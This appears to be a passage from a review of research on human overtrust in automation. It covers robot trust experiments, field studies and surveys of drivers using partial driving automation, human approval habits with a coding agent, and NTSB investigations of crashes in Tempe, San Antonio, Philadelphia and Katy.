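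Kaniarasu and colleagues found that operators who let more warnings pile up before switching modes trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40 between warnings and trust) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (+0.42). They suggest that people faced with repeated failures cannot tell the robot's errors from their own, and settle for the easier way of driving.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The warning count reset to zero whenever an operator switched modes, so operators who rarely switched would build up more warnings. Operators who left the robot in autonomous mode while it was unreliable would also see more wrong turns, and so hear more warnings. On this reading, heavy use of autonomy caused the warnings, and the warnings lowered trust without prompting the operator to take over.

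Under either explanation, these operators left the robot in charge even though they did not trust it much. That may have been the right decision, since they had a course to finish and a second task to do. A robot that estimated trust from time spent in autonomous mode would have rated them as its most trusting operators, although their behavior isn't overtrust in the sense of trust that exceeds reliability.

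A questionnaire at the end of a run can also miss changes in trust during the run, so Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, tracked trust while people were driving. Early drops in reliability reduced trust more than later ones did. An operator whose robot starts well may therefore keep trusting it for a while after it gets worse, which makes this order more dangerous than the reverse.

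They also tested a display of the robot's confidence in itself. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that operators with this display chose between the two modes better, but also switched more often and had a higher workload. Their trust was no different. Only 12 people drove without the display and 16 with it, and their average ages were 37 and 22, so age could account for some of the difference. If the result holds, a robot could improve how its operator relies on it without changing their trust.

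### Trust that builds up before the first failure

Unlike the slalom operators, who had money at stake and heard about every mistake, owners of a household robot may go weeks without seeing it make one. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a safari, out of phone range, and a dull drive to a village where they could check that the cat had eaten and call for help if it had not.

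The robot worked perfectly for most of the holiday, and participants quickly came to trust it more and checked less often. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had gone on safari on those days. Participants' trust depended on their own experience with the robot. Some had also seen a demonstration or read reports from other users, but these either made little difference or had an effect that soon wore off.

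Checking less often was defensible in itself. An owner who started with no idea how reliable the feeder was could reasonably estimate, after seeing it work 21 days in a row, that it had about a 96% chance of working the next day. But it would be a mistake to treat each day's risk as independent. At 4% a day, three independent failures in a row would happen about once in 16,000 tries, but a feeder that jams on Monday will probably still be jammed on Tuesday. An owner who kept checking every three days would have caught the problem in time, however good the robot's record was.

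The cat was imaginary and appeared in a series of videos, and a participant who got bored of the village had little to lose. Ullrich and colleagues also use the decision to rely on the robot as a proxy for trust, and acknowledge that habit and other factors affect that decision too. The experiment still usefully complements the evacuation studies because it shows people checking less before anything has gone wrong.

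### Odd requests and bad advice

Sometimes mistakes lower people's opinion of a robot but not their willingness to do what it asks. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had 40 people visit a house with a companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then made strange requests, such as throwing away unopened letters and pouring orange juice on a plant. People who had seen it malfunction rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. Compliance depended more on whether the action could be undone than on how well the robot worked.

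Some of this behavior is probably not overtrust. People can pour juice on a plant in someone else's house without believing that the robot is reliable, particularly when the owner has invited them to take part in an experiment.

At Harvard, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. For *Piggybacking Robots*, they stationed a robot outside student dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in through a locked door. Three of 16 individuals did so, compared with ten of 14 groups. When the robot carried food and posed as a delivery robot from an invented company, 16 of 21 individuals let it in.

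Fifteen of the individuals and groups said afterwards that they had considered whether the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. Wagner adds that the students had recently been warned about security.

The samples are small, but the difference between three in 16 and 16 in 21 is too large to attribute to chance. Most individuals turned away the robot when it had no excuse, which suggests that people responded to the excuse rather than to the robot. The experiment had no human courier for comparison, and students might have held the door for one just as readily. The robot also made no mistakes, so the experiment is more about misjudging a stranger's intentions than a machine's reliability. It fits the definition of overtrust as underestimating risk, but not as trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants.

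In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, in which a robot gave worthless advice. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or an ally. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind it was and decide whether to fire. The robot, programmed to agree or disagree at random, then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds.

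When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases (about two-thirds in the larger experiment). Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about 50%. The experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians and of the damage from drone strikes to make them take the task seriously, and the accuracy of their first answers suggests that they were trying.

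This meets Okamura and Yamada's working definition of overtrust, in which the operator thinks the machine is better at the task than they are when it is worse. If a person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an adviser on a yes-or-no question, switching makes sense only if the adviser is right more than 70% of the time, and the robot was right half the time.

However, participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they could not discover how bad the robot was. Their confidence also varied from picture to picture, and someone who is only 55% sure of an answer can reasonably change it even if the adviser is not very good. The experiment therefore shows how much people trust an unknown robot when they are unsure of themselves, but not that they would keep trusting it after seeing it fail.

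### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was usually right, but it missed five defects. People who worked with it found 3.3 of those five on average, while people who worked alone found 4.2. Working after the robot therefore about doubled the share of these defects that people missed, from 16% to 34%.

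Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues concluded that people working with the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team.

If they are right, this form of complacency is harder to detect than the one in the simulated cockpit. An eye tracker could detect that an operator has stopped looking at a gauge, but not that an operator who looks at every part of a board is taking in less of it.

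Trust may not be the cause, however. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, and the robot had made unmarked defects rare by finding most of them first. Participants who worked alone came across defects regularly, which may have kept them alert. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a third group that worked alone on boards with only a few defects. If that group also missed about a third of them, the cause would be the scarcity of defects rather than trust in the robot.

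### Does a humanlike robot win more trust?

Designers often give robots faces, voices and manners, and researchers have long suspected that these features encourage people to expect human abilities. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites earlier findings that politeness, humanlike faces and speech tend to raise operators' trust.

A humanlike appearance seems to have a modest effect where researchers have measured it alongside reliance. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a humanlike robot in the room and the same robot on a screen. In their larger experiment, people trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots somewhat more than the least humanlike one, but they deferred to all of them in most disagreements. At Georgia Tech, everyone in the main experiment followed a robot whose most human feature was a pair of arms for pointing. A humanlike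 appearance is evidently not necessary for overtrust, although nobody has tested whether it would have led more people into the dark room. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, describes the effect of a humanlike appearance on evacuees as still speculative.

A robot's performance probably matters more. Robinette and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust, with a correlation of +0.34 across 11 papers. That correlation is not strong either, so other factors could still have a large influence on trust.

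Overtrust has become a more pressing concern now that companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing humanoid robots for homes and workplaces. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot's friendly appearance can shape what people expect of it before it has shown what it can do. To evaluate such robots, they propose requiring designers to show that these expectations match the robot's demonstrated abilities. Experiments are still needed on whether people overtrust these robots at home over months of use.

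A robot's manner may also affect how much people trust it. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small social robot that ran without a hidden human operator, so its misunderstandings were real. One version only answered questions and made brief check-ins. The other offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that the person was frustrated or stuck. People trusted the encouraging version more, as long as it could understand them reasonably well, but they did not solve the puzzles more accurately with it.

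This was a pilot study with a small sample, and because of dropouts, assignment to the two versions was not fully random. The results also do not show which group's trust was better calibrated. Encouragement produced overtrust if people already trusted the plain robot about as much as it deserved, but it may have corrected an error if they trusted that robot too little. A trust questionnaire cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its scores are not on the same scale as the robot's reliability.

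## Observing and surveying people who use automation

Carmakers have sold partial driving automation since the mid-2010s, so researchers can watch how people use it over weeks, on trips they would have made anyway. In a naturalistic driving study, cameras and sensors record people in their own cars or in cars the researchers lend them, with no experimenter on board and no staged failures. These recordings show what drivers do but not what they believe about the car, which researchers have studied with surveys.

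### Where drivers look

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and another 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, single glances were longer, and drivers spent more total time looking away during their longest cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to occasionally look away from the road for a very long time. These looks are probably the most dangerous, since a car at 65 mph covers about 190 feet in two seconds, but an average would hide them.

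Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on a highway for no urgent reason. They compared glances just before the switch with glances just after it. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. They looked less often at mirrors and other things that matter for driving, and more at the central screen and the area below it. The news site ScienceAlert reports that 22% of glances at the screen and the area below it lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% after the driver took over. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road.

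This design compares the same driver with Autopilot on and off during one trip, which removes many differences between people. But the driver chooses when to take over. Someone who is about to leave the highway, or who sees heavy traffic ahead, will switch Autopilot off and also start checking the mirrors. *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2019) found that glances depend on traffic and light as well as on automation, so these conditions may explain some of the difference in where drivers look.

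The same problem arises when drivers switch automation on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, another 2021 study from Morando's group, followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after engaging Autopilot, they looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A gradual loss of vigilance, like the one in the simulated cockpit, would not appear so quickly. These owners may have decided on earlier trips how closely to watch the car, or they may have switched Autopilot on because they wanted to do something else.

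Drivers sometimes keep their eyes mostly on the road while using automation. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) lent 14 people a Cadillac for a month with Super Cruise, a General Motors system that allows hands-free driving and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Just before the system switched itself off, a median of 91% of the drivers' glances were on the road. The camera may have kept them attentive, but they may also have noticed the road becoming difficult, which is when such systems tend to switch off.

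### Whether attention declines over weeks

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and at MIT have followed drivers for longer. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car centered in its lane. Drivers counted as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

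Disengagement with Pilot Assist grew over the four weeks, more than doubling according to Reagan in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). Adaptive cruise control alone had no such effect, and drivers using it were about as engaged as when they drove manually, or more so. Inagaki used adaptive cruise control as his example of a system that frees drivers to do other things, but drivers in this trial did more of those things only when the car also steered.

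*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A was the original ten drivers, and the other 19 were new. Group B drove after a software update that kept the automatic steering engaged more of the time. Group C drove after a further update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Analysts noted from the video when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

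| Group | Weeks | Time on other tasks, driving manually | Time on other tasks, Pilot Assist on | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist than without it, as people might with a machine they did not yet trust. In the last two weeks, they did more than three times as much of it with Pilot Assist as they had at first. The imaginary cat owners similarly checked their feeding robot less often as its record of successes grew.

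The totals in the last column, which combine all the drivers in a group, are a reason for caution. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from only 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist. The increase was almost entirely in eating, grooming and similar tasks, which took up about nine of those minutes, so one driver eating a meal could account for much of it. Phone handling is the most worrying of these behaviors, and with Pilot Assist it increased only in group A, from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time. That is less than four minutes, in about seven episodes.

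Some of the increase may also have been unrelated to trust. Groups A and C became more distracted when driving manually too, perhaps because they had got used to the car and forgotten the cameras. Reagan and colleagues also point out that some drivers try automation cautiously and then decide against it. If these drivers stop using it after two weeks, the remaining users will look more distracted as a group even if no individual has changed.

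There is much more data on Group C, whose drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had recruited them for their highway mileage and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits. These drivers also had the newest software, so we can't tell from the trial which of these differences mattered. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers who spend a lot of time on the roads where the system works best may adapt to it sooner.

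The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that people do other things more often while the car steers. It is weaker evidence that this habit grows over weeks, because the growth appeared only in the two groups that hardly used the system. Reagan and colleagues also cite a contrary study by McDonnell and colleagues, in which drivers who had practiced for six weeks had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it.

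IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second trial, in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car measured attention only by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. When it detected no turning force, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

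In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning was a poor sign of inattention. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond quickly, usually by nudging the wheel. But in the seconds around each reminder, they looked away, did other things and drove hands-free more often than before, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner once the reminder stopped. If a car had used response speed to measure attention, its estimate of these drivers' attention would have risen over this period.

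### Whether looking away is unsafe

Looking away more does not necessarily put drivers in more danger. They tend to pick quiet moments for other tasks, and Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, eating or using a phone should be safer when the car is steering and keeping its distance. In the last two weeks, group B spent about 2.6 times as much of its driving time on other tasks with Pilot Assist as without it. The total risk from distraction would still have fallen if Pilot Assist made each distracted second more than about 60% less risky.

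Reagan and colleagues say the benefit remains to be demonstrated. Federal crash reports cannot yet settle the matter because they are probably incomplete, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). There is also no agreed standard for how often the supervisor of a partly automated car should look at the road, so Moray and Inagaki's objection to the laboratory experiments applies here too. A driver who looks away more than before may have been checking more than necessary, although this seems unlikely for someone reading a phone at 65 mph.

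A driver can watch the road and still overtrust the car. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) cites experiments in which drivers saw a hazard developing and did not intervene because they expected the system to handle it. In one of them, the drivers had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's face would not have caught this mistake, because the drivers were paying attention but were wrong about what the car would do.

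### What regular users say

In 2021, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 604 American drivers about their beliefs by phone and online, about 200 each for Super Cruise, Autopilot, and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Super Cruise did not.

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
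| Text at least sometimes with the system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 44% (18%) | 19% (10%) |
| Think it safe to look away for more than a few seconds with the system on (off) | 76% (9%) | 36% (4%) | 27% (5%) |
| Have had to step in suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

The first row became the headline of IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The headline slightly overstates the answers, because people were asked whether they felt comfortable, and someone can feel comfortable without acting on it. Most of those who said yes were thinking of free-flowing traffic on a highway with on- and off-ramps, so their trust had some specificity, in Lee and See's sense, even if it was excessive.

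The third row is better evidence of overtrust because it concerns a belief about safety. Three-quarters of Super Cruise users thought they could safely look away for more than a few seconds, even though the carmaker requires them to watch the road. But questionnaire answers cannot show how far users' trust exceeded the system's reliability.

People who had seen their car make mistakes did not clearly trust it less. Autopilot users were about twice as likely as Super Cruise users to have had to step in suddenly, and somewhat fewer were comfortable not watching. But ProPILOT users were about as likely as Super Cruise users to have had to step in, and very few were comfortable not watching. IIHS suggests that marketing and design contributed to these differences in comfort. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" suggests an airliner, while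 "ProPILOT Assist" sounds like an aid.

The owners also differed in age, with around 60% of the Super Cruise users 55 or older and a quarter of the Autopilot users under 35. Most Cadillac owners answered by phone and most Tesla owners online, which can affect how people answer. The survey cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of who bought it.

The survey also excluded 256 people who had the technology but never or almost never used it. Some of them had presumably tried the system and decided not to trust it. The percentages therefore describe regular users in 2021, many of them early adopters, and would probably be lower for all owners of these cars.

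Some survey answers are hard to take literally. Ten percent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, but 6% said they slept at least sometimes while driving without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people may have meant nodding off for a moment, and others may have answered carelessly.

Surveying drivers can also give a different impression from filming them. More than half of Super Cruise users said they looked away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, whereas about nine in ten glances by Gershon and colleagues' drivers were at the road. Both can be true, since "at least sometimes" could describe a driver who looks away that long once a week. But someone who saw only the survey would probably expect Super Cruise drivers to be much less attentive than the ones on film. This is consistent with Patton and Wickens's finding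 that trust and reliance correlate only weakly across people.

Regular users can also be wrong about how their system works, not just how well it works. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles. Most thought their system kept helping when they steered within the lane. This is true of the Ford and Nissan systems, but the General Motors and Tesla systems stop helping when the driver steers.

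Mueller then showed the owners a video of their car coming up behind a weaving pickup towing a trailer. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to step in when they have to switch the system back on each time. If that is right, some drivers leave the car in charge to avoid this nuisance, not because they overtrust the system. However, the owners were only predicting what they would do.

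In a more recent survey, Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group, questioned more than 1,000 specialists in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries. According to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey.

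The result shows that people in the industry are worried, but it doesn't measure how often drivers misuse these systems or how many crashes result. Most respondents chose a different leading cause, and the category combines drivers who misunderstand a system with drivers who knowingly misuse it. The survey also included 5,000 road users, but the 30% figure comes only from the specialists.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

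On September 10, 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Secretary to take action over Tesla drivers who fall asleep with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on. Full Self-Driving is the more advanced system and can also obey traffic signals, but it still requires an attentive driver. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the congressman's letter cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026.

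Unless nearly all of the videos are staged, they show that some Tesla drivers sleep at the wheel. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because somebody has to notice a sleeping driver, film them and post the video, and most sleeping drivers probably go unseen. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping drivers, more Teslas, or more people looking out for sleeping drivers.

The video count is a poor guide to how many Tesla drivers sleep with the system on. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023, nearly all of those it had on US roads. If 10% of their drivers sometimes slept with the system on, as in the 2021 survey, that would be about 200,000 people, but the videos show at most 43. The survey figure is probably much too high for all Tesla drivers, and the video count is certainly too low, but the true number could be almost anywhere between them.

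Falling asleep is not necessarily a sign of overtrust. A driver who dozes off after a night shift may never have decided that the car could manage alone, while one who reclines the seat and closes their eyes probably has.

### Software agents working without approval

People who supervise software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, also choose how closely to watch. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from checking every step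 to stepping in when something looks wrong. The extra interruptions are not clear evidence of closer supervision, because someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. The rise in automatic approval does not prove growing trust either. The product asked for approval by default, so some users may have been learning to change the settings, according to an excerpt in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Approving each step may also involve little checking. Users accept 97% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which warns that approval can become a habit, although most requests are probably harmless. Several subscription plans now let the agent proceed without asking by default, so a session without approvals is even weaker evidence that the user trusts it.

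## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study serious crashes, which researchers may not record even if they film drivers for months. The investigators reconstruct each crash from the car's data, marks on the road and witness accounts. By March 2026 the NTSB had investigated several crashes involving partial driving automation, including the one in Mountain View. In every one, it listed driver inattention due to overreliance among the probable causes.

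### How investigators infer overreliance

The NTSB uses "overreliance" to mean using an automated system without properly monitoring it or in situations it was not designed for. The term describes drivers' behavior rather than their beliefs, so a finding of overreliance does not establish overtrust.

Investigators identify overreliance largely by elimination. They use the shape of the road, the lighting and the car's speed to work out how long the hazard was in view, then search the car's logs for braking or steering before impact. If an attentive driver would have had time to react and this one did nothing, they look for reasons such as fatigue, alcohol, bad weather or a mechanical fault. Some cars also store a photograph of the driver and a record of where the driver was looking. If the evidence indicates that the driver had stopped paying attention while the automation was on, the NTSB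 usually attributes this to overreliance.

The evidence varies a lot between cases. In Mountain View, investigators had logs from the driver's phone. In Williston, Florida, where a Tesla driver died in 2016 in the first fatal crash of this kind that the NTSB investigated, they had data from the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car sensed the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

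Inferring overreliance from inattention is the weakest part of the method, because people who drive manually also look at screens and hit stopped cars. In a simulator experiment on manual driving by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, people who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often than people who had taken shorter glances. To show that automation caused the inattention, investigators would need to know how much the same driver looked away without it. Data from a single trip rarely show this, although the observational studies make it plausible that many drivers look away more when the car is steering.

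### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it went wrong.

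The car's radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, first detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 mph, according to Just Auto's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it failed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's explanation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop.

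Hard braking from that moment would still have slowed the car to a little over 20 mph, assuming a typical dry road and a fifth of a second for the brakes to take hold. But Uber had disabled emergency braking, and it had not designed the car to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Nor had it designed the system to alert the operator to a possible collision, according to KJZZ (2018), so in an emergency the car relied on the operator to notice the danger unprompted.

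She was looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. Police concluded that she was watching an episode of the television show *The Voice*. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 180 feet to stop from 43 mph. The car covered that distance in just under three seconds, about half the time between its sensors first detecting Herzberg and the impact. A person would probably not have seen her in the dark as early as the radar did, but would have had a good chance of seeing her in time to stop.

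The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and overseeing its operators poorly, and for doing too little about their complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching, though it had the means to do so. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) adds that Herzberg's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk contributed to the crash.

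Uber's decision to have one operator monitor the car alone is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this kind of monitoring, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator wasn't doing it. It is unclear whether she also overtrusted the car. She may have wrongly expected it to stop for pedestrians, or she may have been bored and not thought about it at all.

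### Two Ford crashes in 2024

The NTSB had better evidence of where the drivers were looking in two crashes eight days apart in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | February 24, 9:48 p.m. | March 3, 3:16 a.m. |
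| Speed at impact (limit) | 74.7 mph (70 mph) | 72.4 mph (45 mph) |
| Stopped car in view for | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic hid it |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | On the road for about 1 second | Straight ahead, probably at a phone |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |
| Driver's blood alcohol | No signs of intoxication | An estimated 0.14–0.19 g/dL |
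| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Investigators never found out why, but its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment. The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to miss the Honda.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. Twenty-nine seconds before impact, and again at eight seconds, the car warned him to look at the road. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five, he looked up three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. He told police he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

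The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, which it attributed to his overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It cited the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors.

The NTSB based the overreliance finding on the short glances, the two earlier warnings, and evidence that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. He had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles, and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. This is good evidence that he wasn't watching properly, but much weaker evidence that he overestimated the car. If anything, his knowledge of its limits suggests that he didn't.

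But he may well not have known the most important limit, which was that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Ford set this cutoff because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars at long range. The owner's manual warns that the system is not for avoiding crashes but does not mention the cutoff. Emergency braking, a separate system, did not have the same cutoff, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of that system to respond to a stationary car in conditions like these.

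At 75 mph at night, then, the car was very unlikely to stop for the Honda. A driver could watch BlueCruise follow moving traffic for thousands of miles without discovering this limitation. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on that experience would lack specificity, because it would carry over from moving cars to stopped ones. The NTSB ruled out the driver's experience with the car as a factor in the crash. That seems right about his ability to operate BlueCruise, but it is doubtful that he knew when the system would fail.

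In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone on Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car. Another car swerved around them, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Then the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing both men.

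The Ford's sensors did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence was then zero on a scale of zero to five, and emergency braking required a five. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

A photograph from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver facing forward and holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Ford's monitoring software classed both her and the San Antonio driver as attentive. Her phone records show no calls or texts at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. Her blood alcohol level was probably about twice the 0.08 g/dL at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse.

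The NTSB gave the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Speeding also contributed. At the 45 mph limit, the driver could have seen the Elantra for almost eight seconds, and the warning and braking systems in the driver's car would have been more likely to help. The NTSB also faulted Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise without its speed-limiting feature, although that feature would still have allowed the car to travel at up to 65 mph, 20 mph over the limit.

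It is hard to know how much overreliance contributed to the crash, because there were so many other causes. The car was going 77 mph with BlueCruise off less than two minutes before the crash, so the speeding did not begin with the automation. A drunk driver looking at a phone could easily have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation. But a driver who looks at a phone while steering by hand soon drifts out of the lane, which gives them a reason to look up. BlueCruise kept this car in its lane, so the driver did not have that reminder.

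### The crash in Katy

Investigators also have to check whether the automation was in control. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the brick wall of a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. The NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026).

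The pedal data show that the driver pressed the accelerator. This rules out the extreme case of overtrust that his statement alone would suggest, in which he let the car drive itself and did nothing as it ran out of control. The data do not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, or he may have sincerely believed that the software was still driving, since by his account he had switched it on.

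The Ford drivers' accounts were also unreliable. The Philadelphia driver said she was driving no faster than 64 mph, and the San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". Without data from the cars, the NTSB might have had little reason to doubt them.

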